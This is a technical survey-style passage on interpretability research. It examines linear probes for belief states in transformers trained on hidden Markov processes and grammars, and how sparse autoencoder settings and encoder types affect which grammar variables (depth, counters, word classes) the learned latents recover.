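The probe may improve with training only because the model learns to represent recent tokens better, even if it never computes a belief. To check for this, the experimenter fits the same regression to an encoding of the last few tokens, with one indicator for each token at each position. This encoding only allows each token to contribute separately. A stricter version has one indicator for every possible string, which means 6,561 indicators for strings of eight tokens from a three-token vocabulary.

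*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that appears to work this way. Dai and colleagues trained it on one three-state HMM and found that a single layer with one attention head was enough. Its attention went mostly to a few recent tokens. They fitted a linear probe for the last eight tokens and combined it with the best linear predictor that uses those tokens. The result almost equalled the transformer's map from activations to output scores. The gap narrowed as the window grew and levelled off at about six tokens.

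A belief probe could score well on this transformer because the last eight tokens largely determine the belief. But a dictionary with latents such as "token 2, three steps back" would describe the transformer correctly.

Another way to isolate what a model has learned is to change its training data. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Google's Gemma-2-2B write ordinary text and added one of eight unrelated directions to its activations at each token. The direction followed a Markov chain on a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone and probed it for the belief about the current direction held by an ideal observer who knew the chain and Gemma's probabilities. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49.

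For comparison, Jerpelea trained another transformer on text with the same eight directions and the same switching rate, but in which each switch could go to any of the other seven directions. This model's R² on the original documents was 0.41. On tokens before the first switch, where knowledge of the ring can't help, the two models were indistinguishable. Only about 0.08 of the original model's R² therefore reflects the ring. The rest comes from recognising each direction by its effect on the words, which either model could learn.

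Jerpelea found a similar problem with the average activation of each state. The eight averages formed a ring in their two main dimensions, but each state always follows one of its neighbours on the ring, so leftover traces of the previous state would produce a ring on their own. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first switch, that ring disappeared, but a weaker one remained in other dimensions. The weaker ring accounted for 38% of the variance among the averages, and the true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

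### Attention computes a constrained belief

The ideal belief update is sequential, because each new belief depends on the one before it. An attention layer instead adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer can do for Mess3. If π is the belief before any tokens, the best sum of separate contributions is

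r = π + Σₛ [Pr(state now | only the token at position s) − π].

Each token adds the correction it would justify if it were the only token observed. For Mess3, the correction from a token n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states.

With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a single 0 raises the belief in state 0 to 0.60 under both rules. After three 0s, the ideal value is 0.79 and the constrained one is 0.83. As the run of 0s continues, the ideal value approaches about 0.82 and the constrained one about 0.93. The constrained rule overshoots because it counts every 0 as fresh evidence, although an observer who already expects a 0 learns little from it. With the 2024 parameters, x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the constrained value would exceed 1 after two 0s, so it can't be a probability. Piotrowski and colleagues report a close match with trained models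 for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and growing deviations outside that range.

They trained single-layer transformers and plotted the main dimensions of the residual stream, without using any labels. The points formed the constrained geometry after the attention step and the ideal geometry after the multilayer perceptron. The attention weights also decayed with distance as predicted, almost regardless of the tokens. However, the embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

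Naming the layer is therefore not specific enough to say where to fit a dictionary. A dictionary fitted between attention and the perceptron should be compared with the constrained geometry, and would look distorted if compared with the ideal one. The constrained belief is also a weighted sum over past tokens, so the simple regression on recent tokens could reproduce it with a long enough window. In these models, the perceptron is the part that goes beyond such a sum.

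The same analysis predicts that a model with one attention head will fail when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a token's influence changes sign at every step. A single head can't produce these sign changes because attention weights can't be negative. In these cases, one-head transformers predicted worse and had an incomplete belief geometry, and a second head fixed both problems. A dictionary trained on the one-head model could only have recovered the incomplete geometry.

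### Five factors in about ten dimensions

When several processes run in parallel, a model could represent one joint belief or a separate belief for each process. In 2026 experiments with three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes, Shai and colleagues recovered all five beliefs with a linear regression. This doesn't show which form the model uses, because the separate beliefs are sums of entries in the joint belief, so a linear map can recover them from either form.

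The number of dimensions does distinguish the two, since the joint belief needs 242 and the separate beliefs need only ten. Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the residual stream. They found about 100 before training and 11 after, compared with about 135 for the joint belief. Their main model had only 120 coordinates, too few for the full joint belief, but a model with 480 gave a similar result.

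They also checked whether the parts occupy separate directions, by varying the sub-tokens of one process while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions they found for the five processes added up to 14, while all five together occupied 12, so the directions are mostly separate, with a small overlap. This separation is already present in the embedding, where the table of token vectors has about 12 important dimensions. That is the number needed to represent the five sub-tokens separately (two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk).

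Transformers seem to find the separate form first. Even in the variant with random replacement tokens, where separate beliefs are not enough, the models collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later. The same process can therefore require different lists of variables at different stages of training.

A count based on 95% of the variance could miss a faint trace of the joint belief in the remaining 5%. Shai and colleagues also note that each belief here corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of that process's next sub-token. So, unlike RRXOR and the two-source mixture, these models can't be used to tell whether the transformer holds beliefs or only predictions. The result is still clear enough to guide the choice of target. A dictionary scored against the 243 joint states would appear to miss almost everything, because the model instead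 holds five planes that are all in use at every token.

### Nesting and counting in grammars

In the classic probing study of context-free grammars, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained GPT-style transformers on synthetic grammars whose strings are hundreds of tokens long and locally ambiguous. Linear probes recovered the hidden symbols above each token in the parse tree from the models' activations. The attention patterns resembled dynamic programming, which parses a long stretch of a string by combining the parses of shorter ones.

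A model can also hold a counter in a form that a simple probe would miss. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, describe a transformer that handles matched brackets by attending equally to every position, with a value of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. Attention averages these values, so the result is depth divided by the number of tokens. After `([()` this is 2/4, or 0.5, but at depth 2 after ten tokens it is 0.2. They found that the mechanism in trained models correlated strongly with this construction.

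If a model holds only this ratio, one linear probe for depth across all positions will do poorly, but a separate probe for each position would work. A latent that follows the ratio perfectly would look like a noisy depth latent. It is worth testing for the ratio before concluding that a model, or its dictionary, has no depth variable.

Wen, Li, Liu and Risteski (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show how far this freedom goes. They study two-layer transformers on Dyck languages with a maximum depth. In their setting, inserting a finished pair such as `()` doesn't change what can come next, so it must not change the model's prediction. One way to guarantee this is for the contributions of the two brackets to cancel in the attention sum. Very different combinations of weights satisfy this condition, and Wen and colleagues prove that the attention pattern of a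 layer can be close to random while the model still works. In their experiments, ordinary training also led to very different solutions. (Under the rules of Menon and colleagues the number of finished groups does affect the probabilities, so exact cancellation would cost some accuracy there.)

The argument is against inferring a model's algorithm from one attention head or one weight matrix. It applies less to a probe on the residual stream, because the experimenter fits a new probe to each model. But it does mean that checking one trained model can't replace checking another. Two transformers with the same loss on the same language may represent depth differently, so a dictionary that finds depth in one may be right not to find it in the other.

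### Reading a dictionary after a failed check

| Check | What passing it rules out | How failing it changes the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Loss close to the exact floor | The model never learned to use the variable | A missing latent may be correct; train longer or change the architecture |
| Linear probe on held-out data | The activations at this point lack a linear form of the variable | A missing latent doesn't yet count against the dictionary; try other layers and other forms |
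| Better than an untrained model | Random weights already expose the variable equally well | A matching latent is no evidence of anything learned |
| Better than recent tokens alone | A window of tokens explains the probe's score | A matching latent may only summarise tokens, and latents for single tokens may be correct |

Even when a model passes all four checks, it may not use what the probe reads. Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they had shown only that the belief geometry was present. Dai and colleagues found that early layers of pretrained language models held information about the prediction algorithm that later computation did not use. A dictionary fitted to those layers could recover such a variable perfectly, even though changing the variable would not affect the output.

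## Training the dictionary and the settings that decide the outcome

Once a probe has found a variable in a layer's activations, the experimenter can fit a sparse dictionary to that layer. The experimenter must choose how many latents to use, how to enforce sparsity and how strongly, and whether to rescale the activations first. For a given transformer, these choices can determine whether replacing the original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions barely affects the output or ruins it.

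### One setup for three languages

Menon and colleagues used the same setup for Dyck-2, Expr and the English fragment. Their transformers had two blocks, four attention heads and 128 residual-stream coordinates. After 70,000 training steps on freshly generated strings, more than 99% of the strings each model produced were valid. Menon and colleagues fitted SAEs to the output of the first block, so the SAEs can't contain a variable that only the second block computes. Changing one of their latents can still affect the model's output through the second block.

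The SAEs had 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 latents, which is one to eight times the number of coordinates. They had ReLU encoders and trained for 5,000 steps. Menon and colleagues enforced sparsity with either L1 or TopK, at several penalty weights and several values of k, and combined each method with four treatments:

- no normalisation
- normalised inputs
- normalised inputs and decoder directions, with a pre-bias
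- normalised inputs and reconstructions

A pre-bias is a learned vector subtracted from every activation before the encoder and added back after the decoder. It lets the latents represent how an activation differs from a typical one.

Scale matters more for L1 than for TopK. If all activations and latent values double, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same penalty weight enforces sparsity less strongly. An SAE can also cut the L1 penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction, by dividing every latent value by ten and making every decoder direction ten times longer. Normalising the decoder directions prevents this, but only one of the four treatments does so. TopK keeps the largest latent values, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which ones it keeps.

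### What the reconstruction accuracies mean

To test an SAE, Menon and colleagues replaced the first block's output with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model generate strings. Reconstruction accuracy is the percentage of those strings that are valid. Their results, averaged over all widths and sparsity levels, are:

| Language | Sparsity | No normalisation | Inputs | Inputs and decoder, pre-bias | Inputs and reconstructions |
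|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | L1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-2 | TopK | 49.27 | 50.02 | 3.48 | 0.06 |
| Expr | L1 | 33.31 | 0.06 | 6.50 | 0.49 |
| Expr | TopK | 99.88 | 99.76 | 69.14 | 0.0 |
| English | L1 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| English | TopK | 92.46 | 80.79 | 50.12 | 0.37 |

TopK did better than L1 in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Menon and colleagues see no clear trend across languages, sparsity methods and normalisation, but the TopK results are fairly regular. In every language, the TopK SAEs with no normalisation or with normalised inputs did best, those with a normalised decoder and a pre-bias did worse, and those with normalised reconstructions failed.

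The pre-bias appears only together with decoder normalisation, so either one could have caused the drop from 50% to 3% on Dyck-2. A plausible reason that normalised reconstructions do poorly is that the second block adds its own output to the vector it receives. If that vector has the wrong length, the sum is wrong even when the vector's direction is right.

The averages also don't show how accuracy varied between SAEs. A score of 49% could mean that half of the SAEs worked perfectly and half failed completely, or that every SAE worked about half the time. The advice for practitioners would differ, since in the first case they only have to find the right k. Averages near zero are more informative. Because accuracy can't be negative, L1 must have failed on Dyck-2 at every width and penalty weight that Menon and colleagues tried. L1 might still work there with smaller weights or longer training.

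Validity scores are also not comparable across languages. In Expr, a single digit is a complete expression, so a damaged model that always produced one digit and stopped would score 100%. In Dyck-2, one wrong bracket invalidates the whole string, so a model with a 1% chance of error at each token would produce a valid 70-token string only 49% of the time. The increase in next-token loss when reconstructions replace the activations would be a better measure, because it reflects the whole predicted distribution and doesn't depend on string length in this way.

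### How many latents should be active

Eight of the ten latents that Menon and colleagues list as matching a grammar variable come from SAEs with 1,024 latents and k = 128. The activations also have 128 coordinates, so a dictionary with this k can reconstruct all of them without capturing any structure. For example, 256 of the latents could have the 128 coordinate axes and their opposites as decoder directions. Each coordinate would then need at most one active latent, depending on its sign, so 128 active latents would be enough to reproduce any activation exactly.

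Training evidently found something better than this trivial solution, since the listed latents do match the grammar. But neither the loss nor the limit on active latents required it to. Perfect reconstruction at k = 128 is therefore no evidence that a dictionary has found the grammar's variables. (One of the other two listed latents comes from an L1 dictionary, although Menon and colleagues also write that L1 consistently failed to give interpretable ones.)

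A limit that is too strict causes a different problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 orthogonal directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 11 active on average. They trained SAEs with an average of 5, 11 or 18 active latents, a number known as L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the directions. At 18, many latents were still correct. At 5, every latent was a mixture of several true directions.

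The SAE mixes directions because doing so lowers the loss. With only 5 active latents, it can't include every direction that is present, but it can add a little of one direction to the latents for others that tend to occur with it. At this sparsity, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the correct directions. Choosing between these two dictionaries by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would select the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error.

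The order of L0 levels during training also matters. SAEs that started at L0 = 20 and moved to 11 ended with the correct directions, while those that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. When the right level is unknown, it is therefore safer to start above it and move down.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose checking L0 without labels by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many latents share a component. In their synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. The check should be useful for grammars, where the true L0 is unknown, but it assumes that activations are sums of features that are either on or off. A belief state that moves continuously through a triangle may have no single correct number of active latents.

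### What a wider dictionary buys

Menon and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss of TopK SAEs fell as a power law in the number of latents (the SAE's width), meaning that each doubling of that number multiplied the loss by the same factor. They take this as a sign that their small setup behaves like larger ones, which show similar regularities. But the range is short, with widths spanning only a factor of eight. Every SAE also trained for the same number of steps, so the curve partly reflects how fast SAEs of each width learn.

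The loss follows a power law in dictionary width, so it doesn't drop sharply once the dictionary has a latent for every grammar variable, and the curve doesn't show the right width. Menon and colleagues also report the power law for the SAEs with normalised reconstructions, whose reconstruction accuracy was below 0.4% in all three languages. The loss improved steadily with width even though these dictionaries were useless to the model.

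Extra width also makes memorisation possible. The English grammar has only sixty words, so even the narrowest dictionary has room for one latent per word, and one with 1,024 latents has room for about seventeen per word. A dictionary that wide could reconstruct well by using latents for individual words in particular contexts, without any latent for a word class.

### Each encoder assumes a shape

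The form of the encoder also limits what a latent can match, however carefully one tunes the numbers. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues derive these limits by treating the encoder as a projection. The encoder computes a score for each latent, v = Wᵀx + c, and then replaces the list of scores with the nearest point in an allowed set S:

g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖².

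For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. The squared distance is a sum over entries, so one can minimise it entry by entry. A positive score stays as it is, and a negative score becomes 0, the nearest allowed value. For TopK, vectors in S must also have at most k nonzero entries. Setting a positive score vᵢ to zero adds vᵢ² to the squared distance, so the nearest point keeps the k largest positive scores. With scores of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, ReLU gives 2.0, 0 and 0.5, while TopK with k = 1 gives 2.0, 0 and 0. JumpReLU, another common choice, keeps a score only if it exceeds a learned threshold. It is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, and the step function is itself a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

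A ReLU latent is active where wᵢ·x + cᵢ > 0, which is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves the boundary. Either kind of latent can respond to all adjectives and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates the adjectives from every other word.

TopK selects latents by comparing their scores. Without a bias, latent i outranks latent j where (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x > 0, and making x longer or shorter doesn't change that. Each latent is therefore active in a union of flat-sided cones with their tips at the origin, or at the pre-bias if there is one. This means TopK can separate concepts by direction but not by length. A fixed k also works poorly if the activations for one concept vary in 6 dimensions and those for another in 30.

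Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points. In one test, six clusters surrounded the origin at 60-degree intervals, alternately at distances 1 and 3. Each near cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the far ones, so no straight line can cut it off from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's active points that belong to the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster on which the latent is active):

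F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster but at most 0.5 on a near one. This may be because a half-plane pointing towards a near cluster also includes the two far clusters beside it, which gives a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

The other test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

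### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), an encoder without these two limits. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and its score for an activation x is −λ‖x − wᵢ‖², so the latents with prototypes nearest x score highest. The factor λ is a learned scale, not a penalty weight. SpaDE then applies sparsemax, which projects the scores onto the simplex, so the latent values form a probability distribution. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount τ from every score and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the rest sum to 1.

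Suppose an activation's squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. With λ = 1, the scores are −0.2, −0.5 and −2.0, τ is −0.85, and the latent values are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With λ = 4, only the nearest prototype's latent is active, with a value of 1. The number of active latents can vary between activations, and a larger λ makes the code sparser. The training loss also includes a penalty, Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖², that pulls active prototypes towards the data.

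| Encoder | Where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | a half-space | a flat boundary separates each one from the rest |
| TopK | pyramids from a common tip | they differ in direction and have equal dimension |
| SpaDE | a region around a prototype | they lie apart from one another in distance |

SpaDE latents reached an F1 of 1 on both near and far clusters in the six-cluster test. Other researchers have since built on parts of the design. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax to set the number of active latents for each input, but scores latents by dot products instead of distances. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on Othello games, includes SpaDE among eight dictionary types. It also adds a variant that scores latents by cosine similarity and so, unlike SpaDE, can't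 use the length of an activation.

### The test on the English grammar

Hindupur and colleagues also compared the encoders on the English grammar of Menon and colleagues. They trained two-block transformers with 128 coordinates and two attention heads on strings padded to 128 tokens. They then trained SAEs with 256 latents for 10,000 steps on the residual stream between the blocks. They tried a range of sparsity settings for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK and reported the best F1 scores. For SpaDE, they kept the regularisation strength that had worked on the artificial clusters, so the tuning favoured the other three encoders.

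The word classes formed visible clusters in the three main dimensions of the activations. They differed in how many dimensions were needed to explain 99% of their variance, so TopK needed a different k for each class to bring the error below 5% of that class's variance. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1, and it was the only SAE without latents that tended to be active together across different classes. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at different sparsity levels for different classes, so no single setting was best for the whole grammar.

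This is good evidence that the encoder affects which variables a dictionary exposes. It is weaker evidence for the explanation that Hindupur and colleagues infer from the low F1 scores, that some word classes are hard to separate with a flat boundary. A linear probe for each class would test this directly. The grammar has sixty words and the activations have 128 coordinates, so the sixty word vectors could be linearly independent, in which case a flat boundary would exist for any division of them into two groups. Real activations are more varied because they also depend on context, but a ReLU dictionary could miss even a class that a flat boundary does separate, because its training loss doesn't reward finding that boundary.

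The scoring method may also matter. In the six-cluster test, Hindupur and colleagues counted a latent as active whenever its value exceeded 0.000001. By that rule, a latent with a value of 3 on adjectives and 0.01 on nouns is active on both, which lowers its F1. Menon and colleagues scored latents by correlation, which the 0.01 would barely affect. They report correlations above 0.93 for several word classes with TopK, so the two studies' findings may differ less than their scores do.

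An F1 of 1 for the best latent is also little evidence about the other 250 or so. In their appendix, Hindupur and colleagues report that SpaDE distinguishes where in the sentence a word class occurs better than the other SAEs, which represent each class more uniformly. Someone who wants one latent per word class would consider SpaDE's representation fragmented. They acknowledge that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised, and SpaDE split one of the six artificial clusters in two.

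When a belief state fills a triangle, latents that are each active around one prototype tile it by design. SpaDE also suits concepts that exclude one another, such as word classes, and Hindupur and colleagues tested only such concepts. But when five processes run in parallel, all five beliefs are present at once. If each belief needed four regions, 20 latents could cover the beliefs separately, but a dictionary with a prototype for every combination would need 4⁵ = 1,024 latents.

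### Good reconstruction without recovery

The six-cluster test shows how low reconstruction error can mislead. When many latents were allowed to be active, TopK had by far the lowest error of the four encoders, but it identified none of the clusters. Hindupur and colleagues found that it had reproduced every point by using just two latents as coordinate axes for the whole plane.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows the same gap at a larger scale. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct width and sparsity level. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch so k can vary between inputs, recovered 3 of 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

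When some directions were much rarer than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were common ones. This matters for grammars because deep nesting is rarer than shallow nesting. A dictionary could have no latent for the greatest depths and still reconstruct activations almost as well. The experimenter should therefore report recovery separately for common and rare values of each variable.

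Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B with some of the SAEs' parts held at or near random values. These controls explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal SAEs, and scored 0.87 instead of 0.90 for interpretability. The same control takes little compute in a testbed. If a dictionary with random decoder directions matches the grammar's variables as well as a fully trained one does, training the directions has not improved the match.

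### What to sweep and what to report

Small SAEs train quickly, so there is little reason to rely on one setting. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* included only one fixed SAE in its experiments on hidden Markov processes, and that SAE failed to improve the recovery of transitions between states. We can't tell from that result whether another width or sparsity level would have succeeded.

The sparsity level needs the finest sweep, starting well above the expected number of active latents but below the number of coordinates. Width can double at each step, as in Menon and colleagues' work, with several random seeds at each setting. Decoder normalisation and the pre-bias should vary separately. The safest way to prepare the inputs is to subtract the average activation and multiply everything by one constant, as *From States to Dynamics* does. Rescaling each activation to the same length would erase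 any variable the model stores in the length.

A fair comparison between encoders also has to account for sparsity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which includes tests on a small transformer trained on children's stories, fixes k at 100 for TopK and tunes the L1 weight to average 100 active latents. Matching sparsity is better than comparing arbitrary settings, but the shared level can suit one encoder and not another. Plotting recovery against sparsity for each encoder avoids this problem.

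Some standard measures of recovery don't carry over to grammars. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two measures that researchers use on artificial activations. The mean correlation coefficient compares decoder directions with the planted directions, which a transformer trained on a grammar doesn't have. The F1 measure requires only labels for when each feature is present, and a grammar provides these at every token. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measure the share of latents that track different features. Adapted to grammars, this measure would show when a dozen latents all match "adjective" best, which a list of top scores would not.

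Choosing the best of 1,024 latents across dozens of SAEs will produce some high scores by chance, especially for rare values. The experimenter should choose the latent on one sample of strings and score it on another. Reporting how many of the SAEs contained a match also helps. If a depth latent appears in 2 of 60 dictionaries, the method can find depth, but a practitioner without labels could not tell which two dictionaries to trust.

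## Which grammar variables the latents match: depth, counters and word classes

A dictionary can have no latent for any grammar variable even when it reconstructs activations well enough for the model to keep producing valid strings. Menon and colleagues therefore searched their dictionaries for latents that match variables in each of their three languages. They list ten such latents, each with a short explanation and a correlation.

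### From inspection to a score

Menon and colleagues started from the variables they expected to find: depth in Dyck-2, the counter of missing expressions in Expr, and the word classes in English. They considered only SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy. For each latent, they inspected tokens where it was active and tokens where it wasn't, and wrote an explanation by hand, such as "adjectives". The explanation predicts where the latent will be active, and its score is the Pearson correlation between that prediction and the latent's actual values. Researchers often have a large language model write such explanations, but Menon and colleagues avoided this because the model might not be familiar with their grammars.

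| Language | Explanation | SAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Adverbs | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.999 |
| English | Adjectives | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.985 |
| English | Verbs | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunctions | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.932 |
| Expr | Last token | 1,024 latents, L1 weight 0.001 | 0.984 |
| Expr | One more expression required | 256 latents, k = 16 | 0.972 |
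| Dyck-2 | Empty stack of type 0 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.925 |
| Dyck-2 | Depth 11 or more | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.924 |
| Dyck-2 | All brackets at depth 0; the first opening and all closing brackets at depth 1 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.912 |
| Dyck-2 | Empty stack of type 1 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.814 |

A correlation below 1 can mean that the latent is active on the wrong tokens, or only that its value varies on the right ones. Suppose adjectives make up 10% of the tokens. A latent that is active on every adjective and no other words, with a value of 1 on half the adjectives and 3 on the other half, has a correlation of 0.885 with "adjective". A latent that has a constant value when active, but misses 10% of the adjectives and has 10% of its activations on other words, has a correlation of 0.889. The correlation of 0.999 for adverbs means there is very little of either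 problem. An empty-stack latent with a correlation of 0.814 could have many errors or none, and precision and recall would have shown which.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a latent's description. Selected activating examples are weak evidence. The evidence is moderate if the description predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative, and stronger if those include hard negatives, which almost fit the description. The ten matches fall between weak and moderate, because Menon and colleagues don't say whether they computed the correlations on unseen strings. Hard negatives are easy to make in a grammar. For the description "depth 11 or more", they are the tokens at depth 10.

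### Depth appears as a threshold

The latent for "depth 11 or more" turns a number into a yes or no. The string `([()])[]` shows what that loses:

| Token | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth ≥ 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depth ≥ 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

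Adding the three threshold rows gives the depth at each position. This works for any string, but a string that reaches depth 15 needs fifteen thresholds. The "≥ 2" row alone doesn't distinguish depth 2 from 3, or 0 from 1. A threshold at 11 is 0 throughout this string. In deeper strings, it still doesn't distinguish depth 0, where the string may end, from depth 10, where at least ten closing brackets must follow.

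Measuring correlation with depth itself would hide much of this loss. Suppose tokens are spread evenly over depths 1 to 15, so that their mean depth is 8, close to the 8.3 that Menon and colleagues mention. A variable that is 0 below depth 11 and 1 from depth 11 up would then have a correlation of 0.82 with depth, even though it doesn't distinguish depth 1 from depth 10.

The published score also doesn't show whether the latent is a pure threshold. In the same example, a latent with the value 1 at depth 11, 2 at depth 12 and so on would have a correlation of 0.87 with "depth 11 or more", even though it would give the exact depth above 10. A ReLU encoder would produce such a latent if the model stored depth along a straight line, since the latent would be zero up to depth 10 and grow steadily after that. Plotting the latent's value against depth would show whether it is a pure threshold.

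SAEs may split depth across several latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs can slightly lower their loss by tiling a continuous feature with many rarely active latents, and that this may come at the expense of rarer features. Depth takes only whole numbers, but SAEs could tile it in the same way if its range is long. The dictionary may then contain latents with other depth thresholds. Menon and colleagues write that the threshold is "usually" greater than the mean depth, which suggests that they saw several thresholds, but they list only one.

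### Bracket pairs and bracket types

Menon and colleagues also describe latents that match an opening bracket with its closing partner, usually at low depths. Each latent's values fall into a few narrow ranges. Its value at the opening bracket determines its value at the closing one, and the two values together determine the depth.

The latent that mixes depth with bracket direction seems to work this way. Its description makes sense if depth means the level at which a pair sits, so that both brackets of a pair share a value. (The paper's appendix defines depth as the number of unclosed brackets before the token. By that definition no closing bracket can be at depth 0, because its own partner is still open.) The latent's pattern is then:

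| Pair | Opening bracket | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| At level 0 | active | active |
| First at level 1 | active | active |
| Later at level 1 | inactive | active |
| At level 2 or deeper | inactive | inactive |

Together, the two values separate levels 0, 1 and "2 or more", except that the first pair at level 1 looks like level 0. The second value doesn't exist until the pair closes, so a model couldn't use this code to look up the depth at an opening bracket. The exception for the first pair may reflect the count of finished groups that the ideal predictor keeps, but nobody has scored the latent against that count.

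The two empty-stack latents presumably mark tokens where no bracket of a given type is open. If both types are equally common, a stack of depth d lacks a given type with probability 1/2ᵈ, which is 1 in 256 at depth 8, so these latents should be active mainly at shallow depths. Together, the four Dyck-2 latents carry little information about depths 2 to 10, and the mean depth of 8.3 suggests that many tokens are in that range.

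Separate totals for each bracket type also don't determine which closing bracket is legal in Dyck-2. The totals are the same after `([` and `[(`, but the legal closing bracket is `]` after the first and `)` after the second. The correct choice depends on the top of the stack, and Menon and colleagues list no latent for it.

The dictionary may not be the cause of that gap. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-block transformers on bracket languages with 20 to 40 types and a maximum depth. A linear probe on the last block's output identified the type at the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. But the model retrieved that information in the second block's attention, and restoring correct activations at the closing bracket before that step recovered essentially none of the correct answer. If the models of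 Menon and colleagues work the same way, the first block's output, which their SAEs take as input, doesn't contain the top of the stack. In one of Sharma and colleagues' training runs, the model used the first block's attention instead, so the experimenter has to check each model.

### The counter appears at two values

In Expr, one latent marks the tokens after which exactly one expression is still missing. It separates a counter value of 1 from all other values, but not 3 from 8.

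The "last token" latent in the table, which Menon and colleagues treat as a feature of position, is also a counter latent. The last token is the only one at which the counter is 0, and an ideal next-token predictor has to recognise that value. No fixed position would identify the last token, because the strings vary in length. A counter value of 1 helps identify it one step later, since the string ends if the next token is a digit.

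The last-token latent is the only match from an L1 dictionary. Its correlation is among the highest in the table, though below those of the two best word classes. It comes from unnormalised Expr, where L1 dictionaries had by far their best reconstruction accuracy. The paper's statement that L1 consistently failed is too strong, since L1 sometimes worked on Expr.

Neither latent shows whether the model computes these values by keeping a counter or in another way. Menon and colleagues infer from the counter latent that the activations also distinguish operators by arity. This is plausible, but they list no latent for arity.

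### Word classes are an easy target

The word classes have some of the highest correlations and are the easiest variables to compute, because the current token determines the class. The model's embedding could place the ten adjectives close together before attention moves any information between positions.

The match is still evidence of learning. The ten adjectives start training with unrelated random vectors, and the model groups them only because they occur in the same places. But recognising which words are interchangeable is much simpler than working out a word's role in a sentence. A small change to the grammar would make a better test. If ten of the words could be either nouns or verbs, context would usually determine the class, and a latent that responded to those words only when they were nouns couldn't be a simple word detector.

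Menon and colleagues say in the main text that they found latents for "each part of speech", but in the appendix they say "several", and their table includes only four of the six. The missing two are nouns and pronouns, which are among the three classes whose role in the sentence affects what can follow. The third is the conjunction, whose latent has the lowest correlation of the four.

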